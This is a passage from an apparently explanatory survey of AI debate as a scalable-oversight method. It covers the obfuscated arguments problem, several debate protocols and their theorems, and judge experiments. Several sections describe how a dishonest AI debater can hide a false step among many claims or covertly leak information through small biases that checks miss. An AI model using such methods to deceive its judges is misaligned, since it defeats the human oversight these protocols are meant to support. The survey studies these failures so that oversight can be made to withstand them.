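One remaining problem had already appeared in 2019, in a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. Without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the mistake. The impossibility of perpetual motion was a good reason to reject the conclusion, but it did not show which step was wrong.

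Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a test called T shows that the number is composite (not prime), and supports the test with a proof in two parts:

1. A certain lemma, L, is true.
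2. If L is true, T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and also argues in two parts:

1. There is no such factor below X.
2. There is no such factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one of the dishonest claims is false. The honest debater cannot tell which, because the dishonest debater has chosen X to make the claims look equally likely. Anyone who could always tell whether a factor lies below X could find one in about a thousand steps, by repeating the question with new values of X and halving the range each time. But the makers of RSA-2048 chose its primes to make finding them infeasible.

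The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof, saying that one of its steps is wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. If the debaters keep breaking the arguments down, both debates end with a small claim that one side asserts and the other calls very likely but not certain. This claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. Finding an error in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater could explain this to the judge. The judge could then treat an opponent's failure to find an error as good evidence for the honest proof but almost no evidence for the dishonest argument.

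Their example from formal logic shows how to hide an error in an argument for any false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both A and "A implies F." Logicians count "A implies F" as false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of these assertions is false. The dishonest debater then defends each of them in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false:

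| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then A implies F |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. An honest debater who is certain that F is false knows that one of these claims must be wrong, but has no reason to suspect any one more than another.

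A dishonest debater can do something similar in ordinary language. The debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They wrote out examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without examining every claim.

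The evidence that this works is limited. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the method succeeds or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, considered the problem challenging but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, however, suggests that debaters are likely to drift toward obfuscation in some settings, since it emerged naturally in the human debates. Barnes also thought that AI models might be better at obfuscation than people.

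### One false step in 1,000

Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and the judge can check 20 of them. If the honest debater knows which step is false, the judge needs to check only that step. Otherwise, the debater can only pick 20 steps at random. The chance of including the false one is then 20 in 1,000, or 2%, so the judge sees only valid steps in 98% of debates.

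The judge would also see 20 valid steps if the argument were sound, so seeing them should raise the judge's probability that it is sound from, say, 50% to only about 50.5%. Even a judge who checked 500 steps would miss the flaw half the time. Under the 2019 rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so training would have rewarded the dishonest debater in 98% of these debates.

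The prime-counting game has the same weakness if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate longer ones. Suppose the dishonest debater's total is too high by eight, with the error spread evenly across the range, and the honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong. After ten splits there are 1,024 short ranges, and at most eight of them contain an error. An honest debater who has chosen at random each time has less than a 1% chance of ending up at a range with an error.

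Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many false steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. If the claim is false but a debater asserts that two-thirds of the papers support it, at least a quarter of the papers they list must be wrong or misdescribed. Twenty random checks would miss all of them only about 0.3% of the time. But if the debater asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

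### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

Rejecting any argument too long to check in full would stop this kind of deception, but it would also exclude many sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for some of their physics questions in the same form as the dishonest ones. Less than half of the argument already took about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any of the final claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favor the honest side, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect. An error in any one of many claims could also have undermined the whole argument, as it could in the dishonest arguments.

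Honest arguments become long partly because the judge lacks the expert's concepts. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Intuition and experience let the expert take shortcuts, which a debate would require them to justify or replace with many smaller steps. Even an honest argument therefore often differs from how the debater reached the answer, so the judge cannot use that difference to identify dishonest ones.

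The truth can also take longer to argue for than a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a claim that is true only if K facts all hold. When they do, the honest debater has to reveal all K to prove the claim, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid revealing any. If the debate is too short to reveal them all, a judge who treats an unproved claim as false will rule for the dishonest side.

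Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are too long to check in full and that a few errors could make wrong. Rejecting all such arguments would leave people to make these decisions without debate, and any limit on the length of arguments has this drawback to some extent. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, also gives up some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

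### The remedies and their limits

The judge could refuse to accept arguments like the one about RSA-2048, because they depend on a problem known to be very hard. The physics arguments had no such recognizable feature. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

A reader of their post suggested a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater to struggle to defend their reasons, because these may be intuitions like the weather forecaster's. For example, an experienced physicist might feel that an approach makes a problem messier than it needs to be.

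Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The honest debater could then point to any contradiction or unsupported statement. Barnes replied that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write out. It limits debate to the complexity class MA, in which a prover supplies a complete proof of manageable length and a fast checker, which may use randomness, verifies it. Developers with enough computing power to check every step would not need an elaborate debate, because they could run a model trained to imitate a human checker over the whole proof.

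Christiano and others were also working on imitative generalization, which tries to put the model's intuitions into a form that people can inspect. Developers would search for a written guide that people find plausible and that helps them predict the training data. For example, if every husky in the training photographs is standing in snow, the rules "huskies look like wolves" and "dogs in snow are huskies" might fit the photographs equally well. People who know roughly what dogs are would find the first rule more plausible. A debater could then appeal to the guide instead of an unexplained intuition. But a guide to everything a large model has learned would be too long for anyone to read, and it would need to be about as easy to optimize as an ordinary neural network. Barnes told Filan that they had no version that seemed likely to work.

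*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, considers a way to catch debaters who claim knowledge they don't have. Suppose a dishonest debater divides the possible factors of a large number into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater multiplies two new primes, keeps them secret, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent the same kind of question about their product. If the copy says that an interval contains no factor when it does, the honest debater can prove that the copy is lying.

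This requires the honest debater to create a similar problem with a known answer, which is not always possible. For example, nobody can feasibly work backward from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that produces it. If the problem is to find an input for one fixed output, creating a solved example is as hard as solving the problem. If the output can vary, the honest debater can choose an input first and use whatever output it produces.

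One reader pointed out that a dishonest debater could also answer "I don't know" to the new question. For that answer to count against the original argument, the judge would need some assurance that the two problems are about equally hard. The researchers replied that they did not know how to formalize this usefully, but had found a different protocol with better properties.

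## Debate protocols built to withstand hidden flaws

Prover-estimator debate is one of three protocols that researchers have designed since 2023 to let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing power. Each restricts which arguments can win, so each fails to establish some true conclusions.

### Writing out the whole argument

The earliest of them, doubly-efficient debate, comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It avoids splitting claims altogether:

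1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

A step can be a calculation or a prediction of how a person would answer a question of judgment. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and supplies a plan: find the studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials of at least six weeks, and combine the results. Alice carries out the plan and gives her reasons as she goes. If Bob objects that she wrongly discarded a study, people can judge whether that study is flawed without reading the others.

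Suppose the full argument has T steps. By the theorem, the honest debater can always win with on the order of T log T work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. A hidden flaw is no longer a threat because Bob has enough computing power to check all T steps himself. This assumes that he can accurately predict what a human judge would say about each one.

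People do not always agree, so in a second version Alice states the probability that a person would give a certain answer. If Bob challenges that probability, the judge tests it by asking many people. Small errors could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that changing every stated probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some modest number K. The judge needs on the order of K² answers, which saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

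The constants are also large. With K = 1, the protocol as written accepts Alice's probability only if it is within about 0.17 percentage points of the judge's estimate, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to make that estimate. The number of answers does not grow with the length of the argument, but no developer could collect that many from humans to settle one step.

The main limitation is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice even if such an argument always exists. Alice has learned shortcuts, as human experts do, and would have to spell them out. If that squares the number of steps, an argument that takes her a million steps would take a trillion to write out. For a large change to a program, she would have to document why every piece of code works,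 in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

Splitting claims would let the debaters expand only the parts in dispute. But it would bring back the original problem, because Alice could split her claim into subclaims that neither debater can check.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate does split claims, but it does not require Bob to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true. In the version that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* now sets out, the debate goes as follows:

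1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the subclaim that is left.

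Alice can earn rewards in three ways. Her opening reward is larger the more Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. In each round, she gains points if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit his earlier probability for the claim and she correctly predicted which way he was wrong. At the end, she gains points if the judge's ruling shows an error in the direction she predicted. She loses points for wrong predictions, and Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

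The reward for a round is

r^k × s × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and s is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To find v, the system draws one combination of subclaims at random using Bob's probabilities. It sets v to 1 if that combination makes the claim true and to 0 if it doesn't. The number k counts down to zero and r is less than 1, so later rounds are worth more. In the last round, the judge's ruling takes the place of v.

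For example, suppose the claim is that a lake is safe to swim in, which everyone agrees to accept if at least two of three water tests were clean. Alice splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each test. There is one round of splitting before the judge rules, and r is 2/3. The opening reward is worth up to 0.44, and the weights are 0.67 for the first round and 1 for the judge's ruling. All three tests were clean, and Alice says that the lake is safe. The table shows her average rewards for three ways Bob might respond.

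| | Bob is honest | Bob lies throughout | Bob lies, then tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability that the lake is safe | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Bob's probability that each test was clean | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Alice's opening reward | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Her reward for Bob's inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Her reward from the judge's ruling | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.44** | **0.58** | **0.58** |

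In the middle column, Bob stays consistent by giving a 40% chance that all three tests were clean and a 60% chance that only one was. This gives each test a 60% chance of being clean, so the judge's ruling on any of them exposes him. In the last column, he tells the truth about the tests and contradicts his earlier answer about the lake. Either way, Alice scores more than if he had been honest, so honesty is his best response.

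Now suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument. Her conclusion follows only if three steps are all true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a 0% chance of being true. He says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 67% chance of being true.

Alice gets no opening reward, and Bob's probabilities are consistent. If she picks a step and says 67% is too low, she gains 0.33 two times out of three and loses 0.67 one time out of three, so on average she gains nothing. She would have done better to admit the conclusion was false and collect the opening reward. To win, she now has to show where Bob is wrong, which she can't do without knowing where the flaw is.

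### Stability, and a sound argument that fails

Honest debaters can count on winning only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true value. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of changing, for any ε and however the errors coincide. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

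For the lake, at least two tests must be wrong to change the conclusion. The expected number of wrong tests is at most 3ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 1.5ε, and ρ is 1.5. If the rule instead required all three tests to be clean, a single error could change the conclusion, and ρ would be 3. In the earlier literature survey example, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim, but rises to 50 when 50 out of 99 do.

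For example, a correct proof might have 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Alice knows that every step is true and could defend any of them. Bob lies and gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. He claims that exactly one step is false and is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step 99.9%. His probabilities are consistent, and when the judge confirms the step that Alice picks, she gains only 0.001. With the lake's settings, she would have gained 0.44 if Bob had been honest, so Bob benefits from lying.

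Bob's answers here follow the same pattern as his honest answers to the obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects both. Setting ρ to 1,000 would make the protocol accept the proof, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward would fall to one millionth, a very weak training signal.

An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol less useful without making it accept false conclusions. This is a sensible way to fail if people treat a rejected argument as unproven. How much less useful the protocol becomes depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) shows that stable arguments exist whenever the truth has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. The method is majority voting, as with the water tests. But the judge needs some reason to believe the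 evidence is independent, which three water tests by the same faulty laboratory would not be.

In the comments on that post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post that introduced obfuscated arguments, and it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that depend on every step. Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

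Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the proof. The debaters would see it but would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using probabilities only for subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would help with long proofs, but a delicate legal or engineering argument can't be written as a Lean proof.

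### What the theorem requires of the debaters

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, then she can guarantee herself an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

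where η can be as small as the developers like, if Bob has enough computing power. Alice therefore loses reward in proportion to how often she lies. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of them correctly at equilibrium, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. With ε at 1%, she could still be wrong on up to 5% of questions, and the theorem does not identify which.

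The original 2025 version mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Bob's workload grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. The theorem's bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. This growth conflicts with the need for stability, because the easiest way to make an argument stable is to add more independent evidence, which adds subclaims. Under this bound, a survey of 99 papers could not be a single step in a debate, however clear its result.

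The theorem also doesn't show how to find a good strategy for Bob, only that one exists. The proof builds the strategy by correcting Bob's probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so running this procedure requires already knowing what the debate is supposed to discover. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

Bob must also know what Alice knows. Irving told a commenter that this should hold if the two are the same model or similar ones, and if Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. A stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob can't rebut. Another commenter asked what would happen if people always rated pleasant claims as probable. Irving replied that such a bias could make even a fully expanded argument unsafe, before debate shortens it. He was worried about AI safety research, for example, because people like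 to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train models with this protocol, in *When Debate Fails*. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about passages several thousand words long, with larger models as the judge. The training did not work. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, Alice's behavior barely changed, and the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. In a sample transcript, Bob gave every subclaim a probability near 50% even though he could see the passage.

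Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and say that scale alone does not explain it. But their models were very small, and they list limited computing power among the likely causes. They did not test hidden flaws, so the experiment mainly shows that the protocol is hard to train and gives no evidence on whether it stops obfuscation.

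### Rejecting an argument for being too sensitive

A protocol from October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, applies to the same class of problems but no longer asks Bob for probabilities:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
2. She splits it into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Her marks must imply her answer under a rule that everyone agreed on in advance.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the marks. If the result is above a limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately.
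4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
5. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if she marked it correctly.

Sensitivity is measured by fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if all their marks were reversed has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under this rule. For the lake with three clean tests, reversing any two changes the conclusion, so each test gets a weight of 1/2 and the total is 1.5. If all three tests had to be clean, each would need a weight of 1, for a total of 3. These values are the same as for stability, and the two measures are always equal when Alice's marks are correct.

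Bob then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her wrong marks would change it, so the wrongly marked subclaims have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. In the lake example, Alice would have to lie about at least two tests, and a random pick finds a lie at least two times out of three. Bob only needs to understand how the tests bear on the conclusion, not which ones Alice lied about.

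Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions would catch a false answer with 99% probability. This is a lot of debates for one question, but checking the full tree would mean checking about 9.5 billion endpoints if every claim splits into 99 subclaims.

In the new protocol, honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, as it was in doubly-efficient debate. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, so the theory treats Alice as moving first and Bob as responding. Developers would therefore have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the new protocol, Bob follows the same procedure however Alice plays. Its guarantee also applies to each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on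 average over many questions.

An honest Alice still has to find low-sensitivity splits and be able to answer every subclaim. If she can, she wins every time, so a single loss proves that she made a mistake. But the proof defines the judge's answers as correct. If a judge errs on 1% of questions, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of 4,700 debates, and a lie as hard to catch as the theorem allows would add only about five losses. More sensitive arguments need more accurate judges.

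### Why delicate arguments stay expensive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the protocol is instance-optimal, meaning no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular argument. If every split in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, then any method that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions of judgment. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree of claims.

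In the obfuscated arguments that double in size each round, both parts of each split must be true, so ρ is 2, and ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. To be right 90% of the time, the judge and Bob together must ask at least 820 questions, which is most of the tree. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's share to one question, but the debaters would then have to work through the rest.

The result assumes that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask questions and see the answers, as has all theoretical work on debate so far. Going further would require relaxing this assumption, for example by something like reading the code behind human judgment, which the paper calls implausible.

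The paper also suggests making better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes hoped for something similar when an argument is long and delicate but the debaters understand it well enough to know quickly which part would contain a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often tell at once whether a proposed lemma is plausible. A protocol that could recognize such cases would save many sound arguments, but nobody has found one.

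If an argument has to be this robust, a second debater may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful, and they design protocols with only one AI system. Classical results show that a single untrusted system can prove very hard claims to a weak checker, but they require an exact mathematical description of every step, and human judgment has no such description.

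Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. In their most efficient version, the number of judgments to check is roughly one divided by that fraction, so if 5% of the judgments could be wrong without changing the answer, a few dozen need checking. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote of several people.

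Their method requires everyone to fix the whole computation in advance, while the sensitive debate protocol lets Alice build her argument as she goes. They also cite a proof that a single system cannot efficiently verify every computation of this kind, because some depend on every judgment being correct. A second debater is therefore most useful when one bad step would ruin the argument and someone has to find it. Doubly-efficient debate can find that step if Alice can write the argument out.

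### Correct verdicts that still influence the judge

All these guarantees are about whether the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. For example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict would be correct, but the judge would also form a view about who is to blame, which the opponent had no reason to challenge.

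A simple search shows how this can happen without any false statement. Someone has to find a marked item in a long list, and any marked item is a correct answer. One half of the list, either the first or the second, holds three-quarters of the marked items. A searcher who looks at random returns an item from the fuller half 75% of the time, so each correct answer also reveals something about where the rest are. A searcher who already knew which half was fuller could reveal more by choosing where to look.

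Holland and colleagues analyze this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. Alice knows a secret bit that has nothing to do with the question. She adds a small amount, Δ, to each of her probabilities if the bit is 1, and subtracts it if the bit is −1. If Δ is small enough, Bob's checks do not catch her, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The leaked information grows in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of steps, until the bit is fully revealed.

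With K = 1, Δ has to be below about 0.04 percentage points, and revealing most of the secret would take on the order of millions of steps. A short debate would leak very little this way. But ordinary language gives a debater much more freedom than tiny changes to a probability, and the bridge example needs only a few well-chosen pieces of evidence. The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge would notice it or be persuaded by it.

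As a partial remedy, Bob can also object when Alice's probabilities have been off in the same direction over many steps. Checking a window of W steps can detect a steady bias about √W times smaller. A debater with that much bias wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased one still wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true. Checking the longer window takes the judge more work. The check also measures only the average error, so a debater could avoid it by alternating the direction of the changes in a fixed pattern.

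This matters most when the judge has other decisions to make. For example, someone who rules on the bridge may also help decide whom to sue. Developers could limit who reads the transcripts or how long debates run, but Holland and colleagues note that developers would need to study how each limit affects the accuracy of verdicts.

### Simple arguments and simple proposals

These protocols require the argument to be simple in different ways. Doubly-efficient debate requires an argument short enough to write out in full, though it may depend on every step. The sensitive debate protocol allows an argument far too long to write out, but it must have low sensitivity at each split and few rounds of splitting. The quantity ρ^d combines the sensitivity and the number of rounds to measure how hard the argument is to check, and it does not depend on the size of the proposal.

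A very simple proposal can need a very complex argument. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A short program could search for a counterexample and stop if it found one. We know the program would never stop because Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved the theorem in work published in 1995. The program is easy to understand, but very few people can follow the published proof, which is well over 100 pages long and would fail if any necessary step contained an error.

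Simpler proposals often have simpler arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably contains bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and Alice could not show that he was wrong. She would do better to write code that she can support with many separate tests, so a rule about arguments can also change which proposals she makes.

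But a stable argument can also require a larger proposal. A cooling system with three pumps, any two of which are enough, has more parts than a system with one. The argument that it will keep working is more stable because it still holds if there is a mistake about any one pump. A judge who insisted on the simplest design would choose the single pump, and the argument for its safety would depend entirely on that pump.

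## How human and AI judges have done in experiments

The proofs behind these protocols describe idealized judges, but experiments need real judges and questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge cannot. Researchers have made questions hard by hiding something from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters have read, by choosing a judge who knows little about the subject, as OpenAI did in its physics debates, or by posing a problem that the judge could not work out even with all the material. Hiding a story makes a question hard without making it complex, since a judge who could read the story might answer at once. Only the other two methods test whether debate can handle complexity.

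### Hidden images and hidden stories

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few pixels, never saw the whole image. Given six random pixels from the pen strokes, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of images.

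The liar had to name a digit in advance. Without this rule, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Some lies worked better than others because debaters could reveal only pixels from the strokes. An honest debater defending a 5, for example, could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, in which debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. If one debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the other might reply that it is a blade of grass. The first can then point out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the dispute narrows until one pixel settles it. The researchers found it extremely difficult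 to lie in this game. But they acknowledged that such experiments replace "thinks better" with "knows more," since a judge who could see the photograph would not need a debate.

In later experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the usual setup, in which the story is 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Debaters can quote passages, and the system certifies that the quotes are real. The judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

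*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this setup with language models as the debaters. Accuracy was 76% for AI judges and 88% for human judges, compared with 48% and 60% for those who saw neither the story nor a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that training models to win such debates can also make judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had failed to do this.

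Many experiments also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy is meant to represent ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues the other side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

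However, much of debate's advantage in these experiments may come from showing the judge the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls hidden information a poor substitute for a gap in ability. A judge who lacks the facts may still notice that one side contradicts itself, but a false argument that is too intricate to follow can fool even a judge who has all the facts.

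### Showing the judge everything

Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Because the judge could read these problems in full, the natural baseline is the judge's own answer without help. Debate improved little on this baseline, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

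Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps, using 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. One model proposed a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it disagreed with. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

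The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debater / judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, in debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
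| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |

The two judges on the logic puzzles could solve few of them alone, yet they gained as much as any other judge. This is good evidence that debate can help with reasoning beyond the judge's own ability, at least when the judge can test what the critic says. A critic can point to a grid that a proposed rule gets wrong, or supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check either without being able to solve the problem.

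Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31% of the time when it also heard a critic. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept incorrect solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

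Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers present their conditions as a hypothesis. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain on code from 14 points to 7.3. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update from June, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

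Any method of this kind may fail if the supervised system is much more skilled than its overseer. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding backdoors in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

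### People judging unfamiliar facts

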